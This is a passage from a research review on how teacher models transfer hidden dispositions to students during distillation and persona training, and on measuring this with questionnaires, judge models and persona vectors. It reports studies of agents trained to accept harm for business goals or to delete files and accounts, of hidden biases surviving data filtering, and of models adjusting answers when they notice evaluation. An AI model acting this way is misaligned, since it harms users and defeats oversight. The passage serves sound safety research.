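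The two tests differ in sensitivity. A small change in preference can switch a student's survey answer if it is nearly undecided between two options, whereas to name a particular favourite animal it must prefer that animal to all others. The subject matter may also affect transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher's questions cover a broad range of subjects, as MMLU's do.

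### A larger effect through correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) instilled a moral disposition and got a much larger effect. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it, using the same 22 scenarios with opposite endings. A third copy, trained on scenarios in the same format but unrelated to safety, did not differ significantly from the original model in harm avoidance.

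The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so the students could not learn from differences in the teachers' mistakes. The researchers then tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent has to choose between its business goal and avoiding harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

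| Model | Harm-avoiding version or teacher (%) | Harm-accepting version or teacher (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Qwen3-32B teachers | 56.3 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 58.7 | 31.0 | 27.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B student | 51.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |

Granite comes from IBM, yet its gap was three quarters as large as the teachers'. This is hard to explain by a hidden signal that requires the student and teacher to share a starting model. The effect may be so much larger than in the opinion experiment because long written solutions can carry far more of a teacher's habits than a single-letter answer can.

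Part of the gap came from the wording. Tang and Yen excluded from training the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have written different words. This reduced the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.5 for Granite, while excluding the same number of random positions left it about the same. The words that differed were ordinary ones such as "rather", "hold" and "outcome".

Rewriting the answers did not remove the difference, even when a model from another family did it. This weakens the case for paraphrasing as a remedy. The rewriting model also added its own bias. When Ministral 8B rewrote the unmodified teacher's answers, the Qwen2.5 student became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than before training. When Granite rewrote them, the student became 18.6 points more harm-avoiding. Changing the rewriter therefore had a larger effect than switching between the two planted teachers.

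A second pair of teachers, built on Mistral Small, passed on less of their disposition, and Granite's students hardly differed by teacher. The harm-accepting teachers did not consistently make students more willing to answer harmful requests. The significance tests compare students on the same scenarios, so they do not account for chance differences between training runs.

### Teachers that nobody modified

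Planted leanings are stronger than most natural differences between teachers. If a natural difference of 10 points passed on at the rate seen in Liu and colleagues' Llama students, the students would differ by about half a point, too little for a hundred survey questions to detect. At the rate seen in Granite, they would differ by more than 7 points.

Evidence from ordinary teachers is harder to interpret. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned base models on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. They classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive of the topic. The models' answers shifted in the same directions. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Alpaca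 raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The two datasets contain different questions as well as different writers' answers, so the difference in results may not be due to the writers.

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' values shifted after fine-tuning on mathematics, medical and legal data, and attributes the shift to biases in the data. The study had no second version of the data from another writer, so the training procedure could equally have caused the shift. The same is true of *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models.

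In one case, a political habit mostly failed to transfer. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model, found only limited censorship in the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. A habit that appears only on sensitive subjects may spread only if the training data includes those subjects.

### Removing a leaning

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training removes a leaning. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B with Democratic agreement scores between 0.00 and 0.99 and trained each one on every mixture. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all of them to 0.5, while a balanced round of DPO left them close to their starting scores.

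The DPO formula predicts this. Every pair contained both groups' answers, and the Democratic answer was the chosen one in a share *p* of pairs. At the optimum,

new odds of the Democratic answer = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

With balanced data, *p* is 0.5, so the multiplier is 1 and the model's old leaning is already the optimum. The optimum for SFT, by contrast, is the mixture in the data, whatever the model's starting point.

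With *β* at 0.1, as in these experiments, a 60% share of Democratic pairs multiplies the odds of the Democratic answer by 58, and a 70% share multiplies them by about 4,800. If a model starts at 1,000 to 1 against the Democratic answer, it would still favor the Republican answer at 60% but switch at 70%. The real model behaved similarly. After SFT on purely Republican answers, it remained Republican with up to 60% Democratic pairs, became neutral at 70% and turned Democratic at 80%.

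GRPO failed to shift that model toward Democratic answers, even when it rewarded only those. The model probably gave the Republican answer all eight times, so there were no Democratic answers to reward. The difference from SFT may come partly from the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO.

Reversals by DPO were also easier to undo than reversals by SFT. When the researchers halved the last stage's change to the weights, models that DPO had turned from Republican to Democratic went back to the Republican answer on 94% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one, compared with 38% for models that SFT had turned. A developer who scales down a persona adapter could bring back an old leaning in the same way.

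### A persona pipeline that starts with DPO

Open Character Training applies DPO to a finished assistant, which already has opinions from its developer's training. If the chosen and rejected responses express an opinion equally often, DPO should leave the assistant's leaning unchanged. An unwanted opinion in the resulting persona may therefore have been there before persona training, and testing the assistant beforehand would reveal this.

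The pairs are unlikely to be balanced when GLM 4.5 Air writes only the chosen responses. Having it write both sides would make them more balanced but would not correct a leaning the student already had. Bhatia and colleagues found that two standard preference datasets hardly changed models' stances, and that the two responses in most pairs differed more in style than in values.

The introspection stage uses SFT, but on the student's own text, so it is no substitute for a balanced second round.

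The comparison with persona training has limits. Liu and colleagues trained on explicit opinions, each expressed as a single number, whereas a persona response has hundreds of words and may express an opinion only in passing. They also knew which leaning to balance and had a natural midpoint between two opposing groups. A developer worried about deference would first have to decide how much deference is neutral.

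SFT can also do damage when its data are not balanced on the right trait. Tang and Yen tried to repair their students with a standard safety dataset. DPO on that data made the students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still trailed students of the unmodified teacher by 13 points for Qwen2.5 and 7 for Granite. SFT nearly erased this gap, but only because every student now avoided harm in less than 8% of scenarios.

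## What questionnaires, judges and internal measurements can detect

Each of Tang and Yen's scenarios offered a fixed choice, so they could count how often a student avoided harm. Deference, warmth and most other values that a teacher might pass on are harder to count. Researchers measure them with questionnaires, judge models or readings of a model's internal activity. Any of these methods can miss a bias, and some can falsely indicate one.

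### Questionnaires and the habit of agreeing

Researchers often give language models personality tests written for people. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) lists the Big Five Inventory (BFI) among the usual choices. The BFI has 44 short statements, such as "I'm outgoing and sociable", and the model rates how well each one describes it.

A model that agrees with everything will score high on a trait if all the statements testing for it describe someone who has it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this effect is about 10% in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found it in early chat models too. On a five-point scale, the gap between positively and negatively worded items was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5, compared with almost none for people. But *Benchmarking LLM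 Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean towards "no" instead, so no single correction works for all models.

Good inventories include reverse-keyed items. A neuroticism scale might contain both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such pairs to separate a trait *θ* from a response bias *b*, the tendency to give high or low numbers whatever the statement. On a scale with midpoint *m*, the expected average answers are

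forward items: *θ* + *b*

reverse items: 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Half the difference between the two averages, plus *m*, gives the trait. Half their sum, minus *m*, gives the bias.

Suppose a student averages 3.4 on forward neuroticism items and 2.6 on reverse ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. After training on a neutral constitution, it averages 3.9 and 3.1. Its neuroticism score, *θ*, is 3.4 both times, but its bias toward high ratings, *b*, has risen from 0 to 0.5. On a test with only forward items, the control adapter would appear to make the model more neurotic. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*, so the bias cancels only when *p* is one half.

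Meyer's team gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of about 21,000 people. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The team concludes that published profiles of language models are largely artefacts of the test.

That conclusion is strongest for tests with few reverse-keyed items. This inventory was nearly balanced, so by the formula above, most of the bias cancels in its final scores. The 56 models were also ordinary assistants, which may not differ much in personality. Adapters trained towards opposite ends of a trait should differ more.

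The BFI still did badly when the persona-curvature project tried it on such adapters. According to *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, the untrained Qwen agreed with almost every statement. Across the project's 134 adapters, the tendency to agree correlated with the neuroticism score at 0.72. The BFI separated adapters trained for a trait from those trained against it on only two of the five traits.

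### What TRAIT adds and leaves out

TRAIT, the questionnaire that Baines's team used to compare teachers, separated the project's adapters on all five traits. The model being tested gives advice instead of describing itself. To build the questionnaire, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, took 71 statements from human questionnaires and had GPT-4 expand them into 8,000 scenarios. In one, a user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. The model chooses among four suggestions, two typical of someone high in extraversion and two typical of someone low in it.

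Averaged over eight models, this format cut refusals from 54% on the BFI to 3%. Swapping the order of the options still changed 34% of answers, down from 62% on the BFI. In 97.5% of cases, two psychology professionals correctly identified which end of the trait an option represented, which confirms that the items are clear.

TRAIT covers only the Big Five and three antisocial traits, and the advice a model gives in a test scenario may not match how it treats the user. Frontier models can also notice an evaluation and adjust their answers, according to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026).

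Self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly even without such adjustment. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour on tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

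Models' self-reports can match their behaviour poorly even when the questionnaire is written for language models rather than based on human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40.

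Self-reports can do better under narrow conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a detailed questionnaire predicted a model's behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, when the model answered it in the same session as the task. When the sessions were separate, the questionnaire still predicted honesty and social bias but no longer predicted sycophancy. A developer would therefore learn little about a model's sycophancy by asking it in a separate session.

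### Why the teacher should not be the judge

Judge models assess the text a student writes, but their scores can be biased. A judge may favour its own text (self-preference) or the text of models trained on its output (preference leakage). Either bias could have raised the students' scores in Open Character Training's revealed-preference test. EigenBench uses a pool of judges, but most of them had learned from the same teacher, so the pool does not rule out either bias.

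An invented example shows how the preference can distort a comparison of teachers. Two judges, one from each teacher's family, rate the warmth of two students from 0 to 10:

| | Judge from A's family | Judge from B's family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student of teacher A | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Student of teacher B | 6.0 | 6.8 |

The first judge rates teacher A's student warmer by 1.0 points, and the second rates the other student warmer by 0.6. If both judges favour their own family equally, averaging the two results cancels that bias and leaves a teacher effect of 0.2 points in favour of teacher A. Each judge's bias then shifts the difference by 0.8 points. A third judge, unrelated to either family, would help to test the assumption of equal bias.

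Two language models can also give similar ratings for reasons that don't apply to people. On responsiveness, one of the five factors in Contreras's questionnaire, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the difference. A self-report and a judge model's score are therefore not independent evidence.

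The obvious remedy is to check judges against human raters. In Contreras's data, judges and people agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. Baines's team calibrated the judge in *Persona Cartography* against a panel validated by humans. This kind of check covers only the traits the raters scored and the kind of text they read. A judge that rates extraversion well might still overlook deference, or rate one teacher's students more generously than another's. The sample that people rate should therefore include text from students of every teacher in the comparison.

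### Persona vectors

Internal measurements use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading or writing text. Anthropic's fellows programme developed one such method, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes. It works as follows for sycophancy:

1. A language model writes instructions that call for sycophancy and others that discourage it.
2. The student answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
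3. A program averages the student's activations at one layer over each set of answers.
4. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector *v*.

In symbols, if *a* is the average activation over one response,

*v* = mean of *a* with the trait − mean of *a* without it

Adding *v* to the student's activations as it writes should make it more sycophantic. If it does, the vector has some causal connection with the trait.

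The same vector can screen training data. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the projection difference as how far a training example diverges from the base model along the persona direction. Let *y*ᵢ be the training response to prompt *x*ᵢ, *y*′ᵢ the student's own response before training, and *v̂* the persona vector scaled to length 1. For *n* examples,

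Δ*P* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*′ᵢ)] · *v̂*

A positive value predicts that training on the data will strengthen the trait.

Anthropic reports that the method predicted well which of its test datasets would induce which traits. It also ranked real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection, and trained models on the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked and a random sample. The highest-ranked examples strengthened the trait more than the random ones, and the lowest-ranked usually weakened it. This held even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. For instance, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, although the connection is not obvious.

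Open Character Training suits this method well. Anthropic tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three students that Maiya's team used. The rejected response in each pair is the student's own plain answer, which the formula needs as *y*′ᵢ, so anyone could compute Δ*P* for deference from the released pairs without generating new answers.

Δ*P*, the teacher's average minus the student's, would mix the teacher's habits with the effect of the constitution. Suppose answers average 4.1 along the deference vector for teacher A, 3.9 for teacher B and 2.6 for the student. Then Δ*P* is 1.5 for A and 1.3 for B. Subtracting one from the other cancels the student's average and leaves 0.2, the difference between the teachers. The shared 1.3 could come from the constitution or from habits that both teachers have.

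Projections can also show when a trait changes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) projects a model's activations onto trait directions at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). In a persona pipeline, a rise in deference during the first stage would be compatible with a teacher effect. A rise that began only with the introspection data would suggest that the procedure caused it, although the student could also be amplifying a habit from the first stage. The size of the activations varied about 80-fold between models, so comparing students requires rescaling the projections.

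A measurement based on a model's activations can still depend on a judge model. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) uses activations to locate a model's neutral state between two extremes, one prompted to avoid the trait and one prompted to show it. If the extremes score 10 and 90 and the neutral state lies 60% of the way from the first to the second, the model scores 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58. This score changes less with the wording of the prompt than a questionnaire score does. But a judge model assigns the 10 and the 90, so any bias it has also affects the final score.

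### Predictions that miss the procedure effect

A persona vector measures only a trait that someone named in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a more general method. They averaged the untrained model's activations over a whole dataset, then added that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The datasets contained hidden preferences like those in subliminal learning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data found any of them.

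The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, as a percentage. "Normal data" is a comparison dataset without the hidden preference. The researchers treat small changes after training on it as no change.

| Target | Before training | After normal data | After biased data | Predicted for biased data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
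| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the UK but far too low for Reagan. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on the normal data lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%, so compared with that control, the biased data *raised* it, to 3.4%. The method apparently detected the direction of the bias but missed a much larger effect of the training procedure, which can't be seen by reading activations without training the model.

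Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A developer who did not know the answer would have to guess the strength and would probably predict less well. On Qwen3-14B, though, a prediction took only about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training.

### Traits without a usable vector

Some traits don't produce a persona vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi audited 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added little, steerable if the model started lower and steering added at least 10 points, and intractable otherwise.

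| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6, counting "evil" |

gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples of "evil", so the standard procedure had nothing to average and gave no measurement of a trait that matters a lot for safety. Zeng and colleagues recovered a vector for the trait from a fine-tuned version of the model.

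Natural traits have the opposite problem. If a student already scores near the top, neither steering nor persona training can raise the score much, so an audit would have to look for a drop instead. All nine traits for agents, including "ethical" and "collaborative", were natural in both models. Sycophancy was steerable in both, so the method should be able to detect an increase there.

The judge in this audit was gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the two models under test. Zeng and colleagues compared its ratings with GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits and found similar trends. They used answers from a third model to avoid self-grading, so the comparison is evidence of the judge's general competence, but they did not test whether gpt-oss-20b rates its own answers differently.

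### From chat to other formats

Researchers usually apply all these instruments to chat, and a trait may look different elsewhere. In the office-agent test of the released personas, the classifier did much worse on emails than on chat answers. The tester later asked the same models to draft the email without the agent's tools and instructions. Most of the drop came from the agent set-up, and a smaller part from the email format.

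Transfer between subjects is easier to predict. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rate on the training subject, *p*ᵢₙ, and the rate on a new one, *p*ₒᵤₜ, roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the new subject 31% of the time.

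For each pair of subjects, different models' results fell close to the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one model and then predicted that model's results, the median *R*², the share of variation explained, was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. There were exceptions, such as one model that had a slope of 0.16 when sports was the training subject and medicine was the new one. The other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66 for that pair.

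Sycophancy rates were about equal on old and new subjects. If sycophancy that arises as a side effect behaves the same way, a test on legal questions should show roughly how sycophantic the model is about sport. Unsafe advice spread less evenly, so testing one subject could miss it. But every test here was a request for advice in ordinary chat, so the results don't show whether the same patterns hold between chat and agents' work. To check this for deference, someone could fit the same kind of line to its rates in chat and in agents' emails, using each released persona as a point.

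Until then, a developer has to measure deference in the format users will get. The developer also has to run the same test on the untrained model, because it too may be more deferential when it writes to an employer.

### Looking for the teacher in the text

A more direct approach is to identify the teacher a student learned from. An investigator could collect plain answers from several candidate teachers, train a classifier to tell them apart, and apply it to the student's answers to new prompts. With four candidates, random guessing would be correct a quarter of the time. This method would be useful when a developer has not disclosed which teacher it used.

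Curci and colleagues' results suggest that bold type and answer length could be enough for a classifier to identify a student's teacher, which would make a correct match nearly useless as evidence about values. A student can copy either GLM 4.5 Air's headings or its deference without the other. The investigator should at least repeat the test with the formatting removed and the lengths matched. Testing the classifier on students whose teachers are known would show how often it is wrong, especially when two candidate teachers learned from the same older model.

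An investigator with access to the weights can work backwards from an adapter to its training data. The persona-curvature project calculated how much a small step in an adapter's direction would raise the probability of a given text. It scored 40 preference pairs from each trait's training data against all 134 adapters, and that trait's own adapter ranked first every time. The result identifies the trait but not the teacher. To look for a teacher, the investigator would score answers that different teachers wrote to the same prompts under the same constitution.

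### Looking for the teacher in the adapters

If one teacher wrote the data for many adapters, the teacher's habits might appear as a component that they all share. The project's introspection adapters do share a component, which is a shift towards speaking in the first person. The work is preliminary and uses one small student model, and the project has already corrected two of its own errors.

The measured similarity between two adapters depends partly on the random numbers from which each one starts. According to *Personality in weight space*, all 134 introspection adapters started from the same numbers, and their average cosine similarity was 0.145. Between adapters with different starting numbers, it was only 0.014. Two teachers' adapters could therefore look unrelated because their runs started differently. The shared component remained when the starting numbers changed. In 15 traits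 that the project trained twice, it made up 20% of the squared length both times, compared with about 7% for 15 unrelated adapters.

Activations may be a better place to look than weights, because adapters whose weights look unrelated can still have similar effects. For the same trait, the weights of the DPO adapter and the introspection adapter were almost orthogonal, but the changes they caused in the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.53.

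The neutral adapters indicated that the introspection component comes mostly from the procedure. The DPO stage is a more promising place to look for the teacher's influence, because a teacher wrote that data. A component shared by the adapters from that stage made up about 8% of each adapter's squared length. But *What the stage-two shared direction does* reports that this component also moves the model towards speaking in the first person, which any teacher playing a character would encourage. Isolating the teacher's part would require a second set of adapters, trained on another teacher's data from the same starting numbers. Subtracting one set's average from the other's would remove what the procedure contributes to both.

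A large component can still have little effect on behaviour. The project added the introspection component to 15 DPO adapters at 1.28 times its normal strength. This closed only 28% of the gap in trait expression between those adapters and the finished personas, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Lambert describes a similar component in activations, the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues found by having models play more than 275 characters. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with engineers and analysts at one end and bards and tricksters at the other. Almost any persona training should move a model along this axis, whoever wrote the data. By measuring that movement in every adapter, including the control, a developer could get one estimate of the procedure effect without relying on a questionnaire or a judge.

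## A test that separates the teacher's bias from the procedure's

A good measurement can show that a student has become more deferential, but finding the cause requires comparing several students that differ in one respect at a time. The experiment keeps the student model, prompts and training settings fixed. Two teachers, A and B, each write data for a neutral constitution and for one that describes a trait, such as humour. The developer repeats the training in each of these four cells with several random seeds, which set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data.

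This crossed design pairs every teacher with every constitution. It measures the difference between the teachers twice, once under each constitution, so it also shows whether a teacher's influence depends on the character it plays.

No published study of persona training appears to have used this design. The nearest precedent, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), fine-tuned two students, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. It scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. It then grouped the models by base model, by dataset and at random, and measured how well each grouping separated them using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The scores were 0.104 for base model, 0.028 for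 dataset and 0.014 for random groups.

All three scores are low, but the base model also mattered more when Itzhak and colleagues looked at versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. A teacher effect found in one student may therefore not hold in another, so a developer with the resources should repeat the four main cells with a second student. The two datasets also contained different questions, so this experiment could not have isolated a teacher effect.

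### The cells and what each one isolates

| Cells | What differs | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers A and B, same constitution | Only the teacher | The teacher effect |
| Neutral and trait constitutions, same teacher | Only the constitution | The effect of asking for the trait |
| The student as its own teacher, both constitutions | No outside model writes anything | Change that needs no outside teacher |
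| Shuffled labels, each teacher | Chosen and rejected change places in a random half of the pairs | Change that doesn't depend on which response is preferred |
| Human-written answers | People write the chosen responses | Change that needs no model as author |
| A planted leaning, each teacher | The teacher is deliberately more deferential | Whether the test can detect a bias of known size |

That makes eleven cells. With nine seeds each and about 14 million training tokens per run, as in Open Character Training, the experiment needs 99 runs and about 1.4 billion tokens. The persona-curvature project has already trained more than a hundred adapters on a small model, so this is feasible for a research group.

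The neutral constitution could consist of trivial statements, as Birardi's team proposed. Dhoot and colleagues instead tried an unrelated persona, the keeper of a small-town mineral hall who labels fluorite specimens and welcomes visitors. None of the ten statements in its constitution mentions risk or money. Yet after training on it, Gemma-4-12B chose the suitably cautious option in 34.5% of medium-stakes gambles, up from 18%. The same persona raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate by only 1.5 percentage points and lowered Qwen3.8-27B's by 4.4.

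The rise in Gemma is too large to be explained by the choice of 200 test questions, but it was measured in only one training run. The wording of the neutral constitution could also have caused it, since a keeper who logs every mistake and promises nothing uncertain is a rather cautious character. Using two neutral constitutions of different kinds would show how much of the rise depends on the wording.

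When the labels are shuffled, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same mixture, so under the DPO formula the ideal student does not change. Any systematic change must then come from another part of the recipe, such as the likelihood term or the introspection stage. Saving a copy of every student after DPO would separate the effects of those two without extra training.

For the human-written cell, a developer could start with LIMA. Maiya's team used only its questions, but people wrote most of its answers too. These answers have no persona, so they suit only the neutral condition. Human-chosen responses are unsuitable for this cell because models may have written them. Those that Wang and colleagues used for safety training, for example, came from a dataset in which people had picked between answers by Alpaca models. Human writers have their own habits too, so this cell adds a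 different kind of author but does not provide a standard of neutrality.

### Planting a bias to check the test

If the four main cells show no teacher effect, the teachers may be alike or the test may be too weak. Deliberately giving a teacher a known bias helps to tell which. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote transcripts of safe tasks, and the researchers discarded every transcript that mentioned deletion. A student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

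Some of that increase did not come from the planted habit. The researchers also trained students on data from two harmless teachers. One had learned random tasks, and the other had learned the original tasks with every deletion replaced by something reversible. Their students chose a destructive action first in 16.4% and 6.9% of tasks, respectively, so distillation alone added between 6 and 15 percentage points.

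The students in this comparison trained on very different amounts of data, a flaw that a persona developer should avoid. The filter kept between 64 and 245 of the biased teacher's 400 transcripts, depending on the seed, but at least 397 of the control teachers'.

The developer should also plant a leaning about as strong as the natural differences they hope to find, because a test that detects an enormous bias may still miss a slight one. They should plant it in both teachers, because different teachers seem to express the same bias in different words, and a test that detects deference in teacher A's prose might miss it in B's. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) identified the topic of a hidden bias by comparing the meaning of a dataset's answers with that of clean answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their method scored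 0.83 when they knew which teacher had written the data and 0.46 when they did not.

### An invented example

Suppose a judge unrelated to either teacher rates deference from 0 to 100, and the untrained student scores 50. These invented scores are averages over the seeds in each cell:

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral constitution | 58 | 52 |
| Humorous constitution | 70 | 64 |

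Four quantities follow:

- Difference between teachers: ½[(58 − 52) + (70 − 64)] = 6
- Effect of the humorous constitution: ½[(70 − 58) + (64 − 52)] = 12
- Interaction: (70 − 58) − (64 − 52) = 0
- Average shift in the neutral runs: ½(58 + 52) − 50 = 5

Humour adds the same 12 points whichever teacher writes the data, so the interaction is zero. Those points are a side effect, because the constitution contains no instruction to be deferential. If teacher A's humorous student had scored 76, the interaction would be 6, which would suggest that A treats deference as part of being funny. The developer should then report the teacher effect separately for each constitution, since the average would describe neither constitution.

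The shift of 5 is the hardest to interpret. It averages a rise of 8 with teacher A and a rise of 2 with teacher B. (The apology example took the smallest change in any run as the procedure effect, which would be 2 here.) Let *p* be the change due to the procedure, and *a* and *b* the changes due to each teacher's own leaning. Then

*p* + *a* = 8

*p* + *b* = 2

Subtracting gives *a* − *b* = 6, but *p* is still unknown. The procedure might add 5 points while the teachers add 3 and −3. Or the procedure might add nothing while both teachers make the student more deferential, one by 8 points and the other by 2. Adding a third teacher would not determine *p*, because each new teacher adds one equation and one unknown.

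The other cells narrow the possibilities. Suppose the student scores 54 after teaching itself with the neutral constitution. If it adds no leaning of its own as teacher, *p* is about 4, so *a* is about 4 and *b* is about −2. If students trained on shuffled labels also score 53, then about 3 points of the shift do not depend on the preferences, and the introspection stage and the likelihood term are the possible causes to check.

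### How many seeds

Two students trained with different seeds will differ even if everything else is the same. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating the training with a new seed to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. It found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error from sampling test questions, which is the error researchers usually report. Adding test questions reduces only the sampling error.

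If scores in a cell have a standard deviation of 3 between seeds, the average of *n* seeds has a variance of 9/*n*. The teacher difference is half the sum of two cell averages minus half the sum of the other two, so its variance is

4 × ¼ × 9/*n* = 9/*n*

and its standard error is 3/√*n*. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

| Standard error of | Formula | 3 seeds | 9 seeds | 25 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
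| Teacher difference or constitution effect | 3/√*n* | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 6/√*n* | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Average shift in the neutral runs | 3/√(2*n*) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With nine seeds per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the teacher difference runs from about 4 to 8. The interaction estimate is 0 with a standard error of 2, so its interval runs from about −4 to 4, which is too wide to conclude that there is no interaction.

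A standard deviation of 3 may be realistic for some measurements and too low for others. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve small language models, most standard deviations between seeds on tests of ability were one to three points, but one was 6.9. Scores for dispositions can vary more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

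The three main students in the deletion experiment chose destructive actions first at rates from 8.8% to 59.8%, with an average of 35.5% and a standard deviation of about 26 points. At that spread, nine seeds per cell would leave a standard error of nearly 9 points, and a teacher effect of 6 points would be too small to detect. A developer should therefore train a few students in one cell first and use their spread to decide how many seeds the full experiment needs.

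The teacher should write new data for each seed. Suppose the total variance is 9, with 4 from differences between datasets and 5 from training. If each teacher writes one dataset per constitution and the developer trains nine students on it, all nine share whatever was unusual about that dataset. The variance of a cell average is then 4 + 5/9, and the standard error of the teacher difference is 2.1 instead of 1. The statistical software would report about 0.7, because its calculation includes only the variation between the nine students.

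### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a developer runs three seeds per cell and finds a teacher difference of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 6. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are as consistent with a difference of 6 as with one of −2. A developer who wanted to report a neutral teacher could get a nonsignificant result by running too few seeds.

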